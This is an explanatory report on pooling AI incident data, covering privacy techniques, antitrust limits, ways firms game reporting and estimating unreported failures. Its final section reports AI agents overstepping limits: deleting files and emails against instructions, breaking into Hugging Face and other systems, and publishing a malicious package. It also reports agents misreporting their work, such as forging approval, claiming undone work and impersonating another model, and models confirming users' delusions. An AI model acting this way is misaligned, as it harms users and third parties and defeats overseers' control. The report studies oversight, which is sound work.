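In an AI version of Sentinel, each deployer would keep a table with one row per task. The row would record the exact model version, the type of task, the model's access to tools and files, and what happened afterwards. To investigate deleted folders, the central body would send each deployer a program that counts, for each model version, the runs with full access and the runs in which the agent deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete. The deployer would return only these counts, without sharing any conversations.

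The main obstacle is that most of these tables don't exist. Insurers record treatments because they have to pay for them, and Sentinel reuses those records. A law firm has no comparable reason to record whether a lawyer later corrected a model's draft. A similar system for AI would therefore need someone to pay for recording outcomes. It would also need a shared vocabulary of failures and reliable version names from developers. Deployers would have to check each program before running it, because a careless or malicious one could copy out conversation text.

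HHS OIG suggests that queries of this kind could let hospitals' safety organisations keep their different data formats. That seems optimistic, because software can convert one format to another, but if one hospital counts every fall as harm and another counts only falls that cause a fracture, the combined total will mean little.

Much of the evidence about AI failures is in free text, where a simple counting program would miss it. Anthropic's Clio, published in December 2024, summarises conversations without employees reading them. A model notes features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out identifying details. Other software groups similar conversations, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before employees browse the groups.

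Anthropic has used Clio to find a network of accounts that produced spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did. A central body would look for scattered problems like this.

Clio's privacy depends on models following their instructions and has no mathematical guarantee. An attacker with enough accounts could also try to push a small group over the minimum size by adding similar conversations. The minimum also removes rare failures. If it were 50 users, the 40 people whose folders the coding agent wiped in the earlier example would never appear as a group. Anthropic must still process the original conversations, so Clio protects users from curious employees and outsiders but hides nothing from the company's systems.

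A central body could ask each developer or large deployer to run the same summarising software with the same questions. The body would need to test that software on invented conversations with known failures, because a model that summarises a failed task too favourably could hide the failure.

### Adding up numbers that nobody can see

Counts can also reveal confidential information. In the example of 200 deployers that expect 40 failures a month between them, about 164 would report no failures, 33 would report one, and three or four would report more. From each reply, the central body would learn whether that firm had a failure. Medicare's data rules forbid publishing counts from 1 to 10, to protect patients. If every deployer withheld counts that small, the total would omit almost all the failures.

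Secure computation avoids exposing each deployer's count by calculating the total from disguised inputs. In a simple version, each deployer splits its count into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. If the count is below 1,000, the last three digits of the two numbers' sum give the true count.

| | True count | Sent to server 1 | Sent to server 2 |
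|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer A | 1 | 734 | 267 |
| Deployer B | 0 | 412 | 588 |
| Deployer C | 2 | 95 | 907 |
| Total (last three digits) | 3 | 241 | 762 |

The servers publish their totals, 241 and 762, which add up to 1,003. The last three digits give the correct answer, 3. Neither server can learn anything about a deployer from the number it received. Employers in Boston have used this kind of method to measure the city's gender pay gap without showing one another their payrolls.

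The protection fails if the two organisations compare the numbers they received. It also hides only the inputs, so the totals can still reveal a deployer's count. If the servers calculate one total for all three deployers and another for A and B alone, anyone who sees both can subtract the second from the first to get C's count. The method can reject an impossible value, such as a negative count, but it cannot detect a false one that is plausible, such as a zero entered in place of a higher count.

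Adding counts this way takes little computation, but complicated analysis takes much more, whether the servers use split numbers or homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting them. Running a large language model on encrypted conversations would be far slower than running it normally, so secure computation can't yet replace a system like Clio at scale. Secure computation also makes errors harder to investigate. If the total suddenly doubles, the central body can't look up which deployer caused the increase and would have to ask all 200 to check their own logs.

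### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a published result by adding random noise to it. Take two sets of data that differ in a single record. A method has ε-differential privacy if, for every possible set of results S,

P(result in S with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S without it)

The same must hold with the two sets of data swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. With ε = 1, seeing the result can change the odds that a particular record is present by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the data included a certain deletion could become at most 73% sure.

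For a count, the usual method adds noise drawn from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes large values rare. The scale of the noise is the most that one record can change the result, divided by ε. One deletion changes the total by 1, so ε = 1 requires noise of scale 1, which has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4.

How much the noise obscures a fault depends on who adds it. In the example, the fault raises the expected number of failures from 40 to 80. Without the fault or any noise, the count has a variance of 40. Noise of scale 1 has a variance of 2, so the total variance is 42 if the central body adds noise once and 440 if each of the 200 deployers adds its own.

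| Who adds noise | Standard deviation of a normal month's total | The excess of 40, in standard deviations | Power with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | √40 = 6.3 | 6.3 | over 99.9% |
| The central body, once | √42 = 6.5 | 6.2 | over 99.9% |
| Each deployer | √440 = 21.0 | 1.9 | about 60% |

Adding noise once has almost no effect on detection here, but the deployers must trust the central body with the true total. If each deployer adds its own noise, they need not trust anyone, but the central body would miss the fault in about four months out of ten. If deployers report only 5% of failures, the excess shrinks to two, which would be one standard deviation when noise is added once and a tenth of one when every deployer adds noise.

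Secure computation can remove most of this trade-off. Each deployer adds a small fraction of the noise to its count before splitting that number, so that the combined noise has a scale of roughly 1. Nobody sees a deployer's true count, and the total is almost as accurate as if a trusted body had added the noise. However, each deployer must trust most of the others to add their fraction.

So far the guarantee covers only a single deletion. A deployer with 300 deletions would still stand out, and a firm may care more about its own reputation than about any one event. It would help to count each deployer at most once a month, as suggested earlier for runaway scripts. One firm could then change the monthly total by at most 1, so the same noise would protect its whole contribution for that month. The fault would still be detectable, with an excess of 30 deployers, or 5.3 standard deviations.

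Repeated publication weakens this protection because the noise averages out. Twelve monthly results with ε = 1 add up to ε = 12 for a deployer that appears in all of them, which guarantees very little. Keeping the yearly total at 1 would require noise of scale 12 each month, and the excess would fall to about 1.7 standard deviations. Publishing counts for 1,000 types of failure raises the same problem if one deployer can appear in many of them. A central body would do better to publish a few carefully chosen results than a detailed table every week.

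### Sharing among competitors

Pooling data can raise antitrust problems even when the data expose no user. The US and the EU prohibit agreements between companies that restrict competition, and exchanging sensitive business information can amount to such an agreement or help to prove one. Sharing a count of deleted folders is unlikely to raise this problem, but calculating a failure rate also requires the number of tasks that each model runs. Sharing that number is riskier because competitors can use it to track demand.

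For years, US antitrust guidelines for healthcare gave some idea of what competitors could safely share. They could exchange price and cost data through a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each figure combined data from at least five providers, with none contributing more than 25%. The Justice Department withdrew the guidelines in 2023, but frontier AI developers would struggle to meet such a test anyway. If two developers contribute to a total, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. With three, each can learn the sum of its two rivals' figures.

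There are enough deployers that pooling their figures can hide each one's data, but a figure for one model version always concerns a single developer. The central body could publish the version's failure rate without the number of tasks. It would also have to round the margin of error, because an expert could use the rate and a precise margin to estimate the number of tasks.

Existing cooperation between AI developers is narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information on exploitable flaws, on attempts to misuse or break into models, and on dangerous capabilities. An AI medical scribe's occasional errors in recording doses would probably fit none of these categories. It is also unclear how the companies use the agreement.

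Companies face less antitrust risk if a law requires each to report separately to a public body, because they have made no agreement with one another. The risk returns if they meet to discuss the results and jointly decide to delay a release or withdraw a feature. In a temporary 2015 law, Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, and it could do the same for AI outcomes. The exemption would need to cover failure data but not prices, customers or product plans.

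### What should stay public

Rules that keep reports confidential can exclude information from the people who were harmed. Most of the patient safety organisations that HHS OIG interviewed do not accept reports from patients, partly because they are unsure whether the legal privilege that protects reports would cover those from patients.

Two proposals for AI reporting would give some recipients more detail than others. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests "differential disclosure" to ease concerns about intellectual property. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a US reporting hub that would keep reports confidential and let only government agencies see sensitive technical details. Both would protect developers' secrets, but if only government agencies can check the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether those agencies have overlooked a problem or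 wrongly blamed a product.

Drug regulators take a better approach, keeping the patient's identity confidential but publishing the name of the drug. For AI, this would mean protecting the identities of users and deployers but naming the model version, since a hospital can't avoid a faulty version without knowing which one it is. Early publication can harm a product that later turns out to be safe, and developers will object to it for that reason, but the FDA accepts this risk for drugs.

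A central body could also publish its methods and let independent researchers submit their own queries, under the same limits on results. Sentinel already publishes its tools and many of its results, though the suspected harm in one study of hormonal contraceptives is blacked out in its 2025 assessment. A short delay in publishing may be reasonable while investigators check a signal or a developer fixes a weakness that attackers could exploit. The rules should set a deadline in advance and require a published reason for any extension.

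## How reporting can be gamed, and what limits it

If a central body names the model version behind a failure, a high count of reported failures can drive customers away from the developer and lead to lawsuits. Developers, and deployers that fear being blamed themselves, then have a reason to lower the count without fixing anything, and they can often do so without lying.

In the example of 200 deployers, a faulty version raises the number of deleted folders from 40 to 80 a month, across four million tasks. Each method in this table would make a month with 80 deleted folders look normal, or at least less alarming.

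| Method | What the company does | What the central body sees |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Deployers stop checking half of their tasks for deletions | 40 deletions |
| Narrow classification | Deployers file half of the deletions under another label | 40 deletions |
| Late filing | Deployers send half of the reports six months later | 40 deletions this month |
| Blaming the user | Deployers put half down to user error and leave them out | 40 deletions |
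| Inflating exposure | The developer adds four million tasks in which the model had no access to files | 80 deletions, but still one per 100,000 tasks |
| Splitting versions | The developer spreads the tasks over 20 version names | About four deletions per version, where two would be normal |
| Padding | The developer sends in trivial reports on other problems | 80 deletions, but a smaller share of the version's reports |

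### Missed, relabelled and late reports

A company that must report only the failures it knows about has an incentive not to look for more. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed the collection to transmit crash data. It learned of one crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. Nothing suggests that Ford avoided the information on purpose, but the rules gave it little reason to look. Consumer Reports proposes requiring any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to find and report crashes. A similar requirement would be reasonable for an AI developer that hosts its own model and can search for destructive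 commands, but harsh on a small deployer that keeps few logs.

Companies can game reporting through classification when one label carries lighter duties than another. A carmaker, for example, could avoid reporting minor crashes by labelling automated driving as driver assistance. NHTSA found that companies had misclassified their systems in both directions, which suggests confusion more than strategy. A central body can reduce the problem by asking for a plain description of what happened, such as "the agent deleted files that nobody had asked it to delete", and assigning the category itself.

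Blaming the user is hard to police because the accusation is often partly true. The users who lost their folders in July 2026 had given the model full access. Under the FDA's rules for medical devices, an event can still be reportable if user error contributed to it, as Babic and colleagues note, so a manufacturer can't avoid reporting by blaming the nurse. Similarly, the 30-second rule in US crash reporting stops a company from avoiding a report because its software handed control back to the driver just before impact. An AI rule could likewise count every unrequested deletion and record the alleged cause separately. If users of one model make the same "mistake" far more often than users of another, the model's design probably contributes to it.

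Late filing gives a company time to replace a product before anyone sees the pattern. US device manufacturers have 30 days to report an event after they learn of it. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes an analysis of 4.4 million reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers sent 71% on time, 4.5% between one and six months after learning of the event, and 9.1% after more than six months. The headline figure of 1.2 million late reports is too high because it includes 685,094 with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Among reports with usable dates, 16% were late, including 22% of those for the riskiest class of device and 7% of those for the least risky.

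Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. The researchers could not tell why companies reported late. A missing date can hide a delay, so a central body should treat an undated report as late until the company supplies the date.

In September 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla why it had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The agency also asked about crashes that customers had allegedly reported to Tesla but that Tesla had not reported to the agency. Early information pointed to faulty communication modules in the cars, which may explain some of the delays. Outsiders can't easily check this explanation because Tesla claimed confidentiality for its account of how it identifies and investigates incidents.

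### Reports that the public could not see

The best-documented case of missing reports began around 2000, when the FDA tried to save time on reviewing device reports. Some 15 staff were reviewing thousands a month, many of them nearly identical, so the agency let manufacturers of a few devices send it periodic spreadsheets instead of individual public reports. KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* found that the programme had by then covered about 100 devices and had taken in at least 1.1 million reports since 2016. Deaths still had to appear in the public database, but the FDA no longer published the list of exempt devices, and a former head of the agency had never heard of the programme.

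In 2016 the FDA's public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions from surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, while its hidden database received nearly 10,000. A surgeon whose stapler had locked up searched the public database and found nothing, but more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he surveyed had experienced a malfunction or knew a colleague who had. KFF Health News also found that the FDA had kept 50,000 malfunction reports on a single recalled heart device out of public view.

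Manufacturers with an exemption could gain sales. A former device firm manager told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors printouts of only the public reports. Medtronic, the market leader in staplers, used the exemption until July 2017, while its main rival, Ethicon, said it had never used it. A doctor comparing the two companies' public reports would have seen all of Ethicon's but only some of Medtronic's.

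A separate exemption allowed makers of pelvic mesh, an implant that supports the pelvic organs, to file one public "injury" report with a spreadsheet attached. One such spreadsheet listed 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits, all of which would have counted as one public report.

After the investigation, the FDA shut down the main programme and in June 2019 released 5.7 million reports from two decades. It also reviewed the safety of staplers and later placed them under stricter oversight. Manufacturers can still summarise similar malfunctions, but they must file the summary publicly. Summaries are a sensible way to handle thousands of identical reports, as long as the public can see how many events each one covers.

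Tesla practices a milder form of secrecy by reporting crashes but withholding the explanations. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla files about 85% of US crash reports on driver assistance, nearly 4,000 so far. It redacts the description of the crash in 99.9% of them, along with the software version. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost no descriptions. Journalists have matched the remaining details, such as the city, month and time of day, to local news stories. They had identified three more fatal crashes this way by November 2026, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

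The Washington Post sued to obtain the hidden details. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that Tesla's version data and crash descriptions could stay confidential because releasing them would harm the company competitively, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge was not persuaded that the same was true of data on whether a car was on a road its system was designed for.

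A month later Tesla published all 17 descriptions of crashes involving its automated taxis, which are a separate category. It had earlier argued that disclosure would cause it financial harm. According to Electrek (2026), the descriptions largely cleared Tesla, because inattentive human drivers had caused most of the crashes. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, they also revealed that remote operators had been driving in at least two cases. Redaction is therefore poor evidence of guilt. NHTSA could read the full reports all along, so the secrecy mainly prevented anyone else from checking them.

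### Diluting the evidence

Padding lowers a failure's reporting ratio by adding reports on unrelated problems. In the earlier example, deleted files make up 5% of the 600 reports on model A, and the ratio is 5. If the developer sends in 600 unrelated reports, the share falls to 2.5% and the ratio to 2.5. Just over 900 extra reports in total would push the ratio below 2, the usual threshold for a signal. These reports could all be true, because the developer need only forward every complaint about slow answers.

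Padding does not change the failure rate. Model A still has 30 reported deletions in 60 million tasks, or 0.5 per million. To lower the rate, the developer would have to inflate the number of tasks, for example by counting each step of a task as a separate task. A central body that calculated both the ratio and the rate would be harder to fool. It could also recalculate the ratio without the developer's own reports. For the rate, it should count only tasks in which the failure could have occurred, such as those with full access to files, and compare the total with the host's billing records.

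A developer can evade any test that requires a minimum number of reports by splitting a model's reports across several version names. If the developer spreads model A's reports evenly over 15 names, each version has two reports of deleted files, and the usual rule of thumb requires three. Developers should therefore have to declare which versions share an underlying model, so that analysts can test those versions together as well as separately.

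### Lawsuits, news and invented reports

People outside a company can inflate the number of reports about its product as easily as the company can shrink it. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* examined US reports of osteonecrosis, the death of bone tissue. For the HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, the reporting odds ratio, which compares the odds that a report mentions osteonecrosis for this drug and for other drugs, was 157.9. Lawyers had filed 84.5% of the 7,027 cases, and health professionals only 148. When the researchers used only the health professionals' reports, the ratio fell to 6.3. That would still count as a signal of a possible link, so the association may be real even though the lawyers' reports greatly inflated it.

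Removing the reports labelled as coming from lawyers was not enough, because many cases that lawyers prompt are submitted under consumers' names. Removing those reports left 46 of the study's 47 signals in place, while keeping only reports from health professionals left 35.

The stricter filter may miss real harms. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* found a similar gap for docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug that is the subject of lawsuits over permanent hair loss. It also suggests that doctors may neglect hair loss because they concentrate on life-threatening effects. An equivalent filter for AI that accepted only deployers' reports would exclude users, who may be the only people to notice that a chatbot has given them bad advice.

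News coverage can increase reports within weeks. New Zealand received an average of six side-effect reports a month about a medicine that patients had been switched to, but 79 a month during four months of television coverage, according to *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*. Some of the increase may have reflected real symptoms, because people who expect side effects are more likely to feel them. Official warnings have a similar effect. In France, reports of a severe form of muscle breakdown more than doubled after the problem was highlighted in 2001, according to *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles*. A central body that issued a warning would therefore distort its own later data. It should save a copy of the data from before the warning and give less weight to reports that came after it.

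A rival could also invent reports. Thirty false reports of deleted files would raise model A's ratio from 5 to 9.5. A developer could instead file many false deletion reports about its competitors' models, so that its own no longer stood out. Language models make both easy, and software that removes duplicates by looking for similar wording may miss a thousand invented reports if each is worded differently.

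One defence is for deployers to issue a code for each session, which a user would attach to a report to prove that the session took place. But a rejected loan applicant may never have used the model and so would have no code. The central body could accept reports without codes as leads for investigators but leave them out of its statistical tests.

### Penalties that reward silence

Suppose two developers run the same number of tasks. Developer X's model deletes 100 folders, and X finds and reports 80 of them. Developer Y's model deletes 300, and Y reports 30. The reported counts make X look more than twice as bad as Y, although X's model deleted a third as many folders. With a fine of €10,000 per reported deletion, X would pay €800,000 and Y €300,000. The easiest way for X to reduce its fine would be to look for deletions less carefully.

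If Tesla's cars transmit more crash data than others do, that may partly explain its 85% share. Lambert also thinks Teslas drive more miles with driver assistance than any other make. Medtronic's record changed in a similar way when its exemption ended. Its public reports on surgical staples rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018, and greater visibility is a more likely explanation than an elevenfold rise in failures.

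A simple model shows how large a penalty for concealment has to be. Let F be what a known incident costs the company in fines, lawsuits and lost customers, C the extra penalty for hiding it, and q the chance that someone discovers a hidden incident. Reporting costs F, and hiding costs q × (F + C) on average. Reporting is cheaper if

C > F × (1 − q) ÷ q

If reporting an incident costs €10,000 and a hidden incident has a 5% chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding it, charged on top of that cost, must exceed €190,000 for reporting to be the cheaper choice. If audits raise the chance to 20%, the penalty only has to exceed €40,000. A central body can make reporting worthwhile by raising the penalty, finding more hidden incidents, or reducing the cost of honest reporting.

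Some existing penalties target concealment. California's fine is for failing to report, and NHTSA can fine a company up to $27,874 per violation per day for not answering its questions fully and on time. The daily fine also makes longer delays more expensive.

A safe harbour reduces F by sparing companies a fine for failures they report themselves. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* finds that few schemes succeed at both learning from failures and punishing them, because fear of fines deters voluntary reports, and suggests that the two aims may need separate systems. The protection should have limits, as it does in aviation. Otherwise, a developer could knowingly keep selling a faulty version and gain immunity by reporting it. A developer should also lose the protection if it deletes the logs. Even a generous safe harbour would not remove the cost of lawsuits and lost customers.

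### Audits and random samples

Audits make hidden failures more likely to be discovered. Suppose an auditor finds ten deletions in a deployer's logs and backup records, then checks whether the deployer reported them. If the deployer had hidden half of its deletions, the chance that all ten had been reported would be 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. If it had hidden only one in ten, the chance would be about 35%, so the audit would often miss small-scale concealment. The audit also depends on complete logs. Deployers could send the central body a daily digital fingerprint of their logs. This would reveal any later edits without disclosing the contents, but it would not reveal events that the deployer never logged.

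Random sampling produces an error rate that doesn't depend on who chooses to report. The central body picks tasks at random, and a reviewer establishes what happened in each. If 30 of 1,000 notes from an AI medical scribe contain a wrong dose, the error rate is about 3%, give or take roughly one percentage point. Lawsuits and publicity can change how many people report failures, but they don't affect this estimate. The central body must pick the tasks after they have finished, because a deployer that knew the sample in advance could take more care with those tasks.

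Sampling usually misses rare failures. If a model deletes a folder once in 100,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has a 1% chance of including a deletion. The central body would still depend on reports and targeted searches to find these failures.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Reports from people outside a company's control make it riskier for the company to hide failures. GovAI points out that the public learned of the 2026 breaches only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, victims and government evaluators. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for different groups of staff. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems* cites a study estimating that aviation's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%.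 AI companies' employees could be equally useful, because they would know if their employer had stopped looking for failures.

Insurers could also collect reports of failures. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers share a database of incidents and require technical reports before paying major claims. A deployer that wants compensation has a reason to disclose a failure, but also to exaggerate the loss and blame the model.

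Two channels can also show roughly how many failures both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose deployers report 40 deletions, users report 30, and six appear in both sets. Deployers thus caught six of the 30 that users reported, or 20%. If they caught 20% of all deletions, their 40 reports imply a total of

40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

The two channels together have recorded 64 different deletions, so about 136 of the estimated 200 remain unreported. The estimate is rough because it rests on only six matches. Four matches would have given a total of 300, and nine about 133. Analysts also need enough detail to recognise the same event in both sets, since every match they miss raises the estimate.

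The method assumes that a deletion reported through one channel is no more likely than any other to be reported through the second. In practice, both channels tend to catch dramatic failures and miss quiet ones. If they shared 15 reports instead of 6 for that reason, the estimate would fall to 80. The estimate also leaves out failures that neither channel can detect. Suppose the model deleted files in 500 tasks, but in 300 of them the files were old and nobody missed them. The channels could still report 40 and 30 deletions, with 6 in common, and the estimate would still be 200.

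Deployers could exploit this weakness by reporting all 30 deletions that users had already made public and only ten others. The formula would then give 40 × 30 ÷ 30 = 40, and the central body would conclude that it knew of every case. An audit offers some protection, because auditors can find deletions in the logs that no user has noticed. If deployers had reported few of those, the estimate of 40 would be far too low.

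## What pooled data could show about frontier model misbehaviour

Some reports about frontier models describe behaviour that looks less like an accident than a deleted folder or a wrong dose does, such as an agent forging its user's approval or claiming to have done work it never did. Researchers call it scheming when a model covertly pursues goals that its developer or user does not share. They have studied scheming mostly in experiments, and critics object that many of these are artificial or set up to provoke the behaviour. Pooled records from ordinary use could show whether models also behave this way outside experiments, how often, and in which versions.

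### Misbehaviour that users posted on X

The nearest existing attempt relied on social media, because no deployer's records were available. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X, formerly Twitter, for screenshots and shared chats in which a model appeared to misbehave. They work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, paid for the project. Their search had four steps:

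1. Software collected 3,391,950 posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. Each mentioned AI, used a word that suggested scheming or shock, and contained an image or a link to a shared chat.
2. A cheap language model, with instructions to keep anything doubtful, discarded 94.6% of the posts and left 183,420.
3. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read these posts and their images and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 required a transcript or screenshot for which a mundane explanation was less plausible than one related to scheming. 895 posts scored at least 5.
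4. Software removed duplicates and experiments, which left 698 incidents.

The 183,420 posts, which the paper's abstract calls transcripts, are better understood as candidates, since only about one in 205 reached a score of 5.

Scheming in the full sense requires both a misaligned goal and concealment, and most of the 698 incidents do not meet that definition. The total also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only one of the two. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop, but it did not hide what it was doing. Another agent failed to start Claude Opus as requested and then pretended to be Opus for seven hours, which comes much closer to the full definition. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, an agent offered code to matplotlib,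 a widely used programming library, and published a blog post attacking a volunteer by name after he rejected it.

Humans checked only a small part of the data. Two experts scored 52 posts, and nine language models then scored the same posts. The experts agreed with each other at 0.70 on a weighted version of kappa, where 1 is perfect, and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. That is a good result for a scoring tool, but 52 posts are too few to measure rare errors. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on them could only rule out error rates above roughly 6%. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to 0.25% of the 183,420 posts, about 460 of the 895 posts that scored 5 would be false positives. The researchers also read many of the highest-scoring cases, so those deserve more confidence than the total.

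Removing duplicates causes a different problem. The software could merge two reports if they named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, and the texts were similar enough. This stops a viral story from being counted many times, but if the same model deleted two users' folders in the same month, the software might also count those as one incident. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some mergers may be wrong. A central body would be looking for this kind of repetition, so it would be safer for it to keep every report and record which ones seem to describe the same event.

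Scheming is also hard to tell from incompetence. In one incident, Google's coding tool Antigravity was asked to clear a cache and deleted a user's whole drive, including years of photographs. The simplest explanation is that it got the folder wrong. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that poor understanding of instructions could explain the most serious losses in their data as well as any hidden goal could. They found no examples of a model deliberately underperforming or pretending to be better aligned than it was, but they attribute this to both concepts being about tests and training. The absence is therefore not evidence that deployed models lack these tendencies.

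### Whether the rise is real

Incidents rose 4.9-fold between the first and last months of the study. The researchers compared this with the growth in related posts:

| | 12 Oct – 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb – 12 Mar 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that mention AI and a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | × 1.3 |
| Posts that passed the first screen | 31,159 | 53,449 | × 1.7 |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | × 4.9 |
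| Incidents per 1,000 posts that passed the first screen | 2.1 | 6.0 | × 2.9 |

The rise therefore remains after correcting for how much people posted about misbehaving AI. It is also far too large to be due to chance, and a change of scoring model can't explain it, because the study used Claude Opus 4.6 for the final scores.

The rise in incidents cannot be corrected for use, because nobody outside the companies has the figures needed. Several popular coding agents and agent frameworks came out during those five months. If people ran three times as many agent tasks by the end, and were 1.6 times as likely to post good evidence when something went wrong, incidents would have risen 4.8-fold with no change in how often models misbehaved. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say their method cannot measure total use, and they list wider use and changes in reporting among the possible causes.

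Later counts make a steady climb less likely. IT之家 (2026), a Chinese technology site, summarises the think tank's 28 August update. The think tank's observatory had identified 1,664 incidents up to 9 August, including 158 in June and 306 in July. The rate fell from a peak of 10.5 a day in March to about 5 a day in June, then rose to 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, only 8% above the March peak.

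Those 30 days included the news that GPT-5.6 had deleted people's files and that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Both stories would have encouraged users to post similar experiences, much as television coverage increased drug reports in New Zealand. New model versions may also have behaved worse. An analyst could begin to separate the two explanations with usage figures and the model version for each incident. The posts alone show only that the behaviour exists and that people reported it about as often in August as in March.

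### What developers found in their own logs

Developers have the denominators that the X study lacks, and two have published rates for sensitive conversations. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, OpenAI (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, the figure Mengesha and colleagues used to estimate exposure. News reports sometimes merged the two categories, but OpenAI measured them separately. ChatGPT then had roughly 800 million weekly users, so the shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that small changes in measurement can greatly alter such low figures.

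These figures describe the users' condition. A suicidal person who gets a good answer from ChatGPT is still counted, so the share could rise because more people in distress use the model, even if its answers improve.

Anthropic came closer to measuring what the model contributes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model and privacy-preserving software similar to Clio to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", the potential to distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's unfounded theory of persecution. The rate was one in 2,100 for values and one in 6,000 for actions. Mild forms were far more common, at one in 50 to one in 70.

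Users tended to rate the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. A system that relies on spontaneous reports would therefore miss many of them, since a user who is glad to have a delusion confirmed has no reason to complain. However, the study measured only the potential for disempowerment, not what users did afterwards.

OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's one in 1,300, or 0.08%, look almost identical, which is a coincidence:

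| | OpenAI, psychosis or mania | Anthropic, distorted beliefs | The X study |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Users with possible signs | Conversations with severe potential | Posts about a model's conduct |
| What it divides by | Users active in a week | Conversations | No figure for use |
| Who classifies | OpenAI's methods | Anthropic's methods | Claude Opus 4.6, with a public scoring guide |
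| What it leaves out | Whether the answer helped or harmed | What happened to the user | Everyone who did not post |

The choice of denominator alone can change a figure several times over. OpenAI found the same signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users but only 0.01% of messages. Comparing the two companies' figures would require knowing how many conversations an average user has in a week and how the affected conversations are spread among users. Even then, the figures would not be directly comparable, because one company counts symptoms and the other counts the model's influence.

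A central body could ask both companies to apply the same written definition to a random sample of their own conversations and report the result per user and per conversation. It would also need to test both companies' software on the same invented conversations to check that it classifies them alike. This would be much more useful than adding up the figures the companies already publish.

### How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

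Statistics on conversations provide little information about agents that break into other people's computers. Public knowledge of these agents comes from a series of disclosures that began in July 2026, and how people discovered each case matters as much as the case itself.

| Event | Who noticed, or how it emerged | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, largely through its own AI-based defences | The agents' recorded actions covered four and a half days |
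| Claude models enter the systems of three organisations | Anthropic, when it searched old test runs after the Hugging Face disclosure | About three months for the earliest case, from April |
| An agent tries to slip malicious code into an open-source project | The project's human maintainer, who rejected the code | Before the code was accepted |
| An OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal | OpenAI | A month from discovery until OpenAI told the government |
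| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | The public learned of it when the Wall Street Journal asked Google for comment | Nearly two months |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic | From July to late September |

In the first and third cases, people outside the developer stopped the agent. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, points out that Hugging Face was an unusual target because it is an AI company that uses AI to defend itself. An ordinary firm might have noticed nothing. Investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents.

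One company's disclosure can lead another to find similar failures in its own records. Nine days after Hugging Face and OpenAI's disclosure, according to IST, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which Claude had reached real systems. The records already existed, but nobody had searched them for such cases. The six runs made up three incidents and involved three model versions. The prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had left the connection open. In one incident, the model published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on fifteen computers belonging to people not involved in the test.

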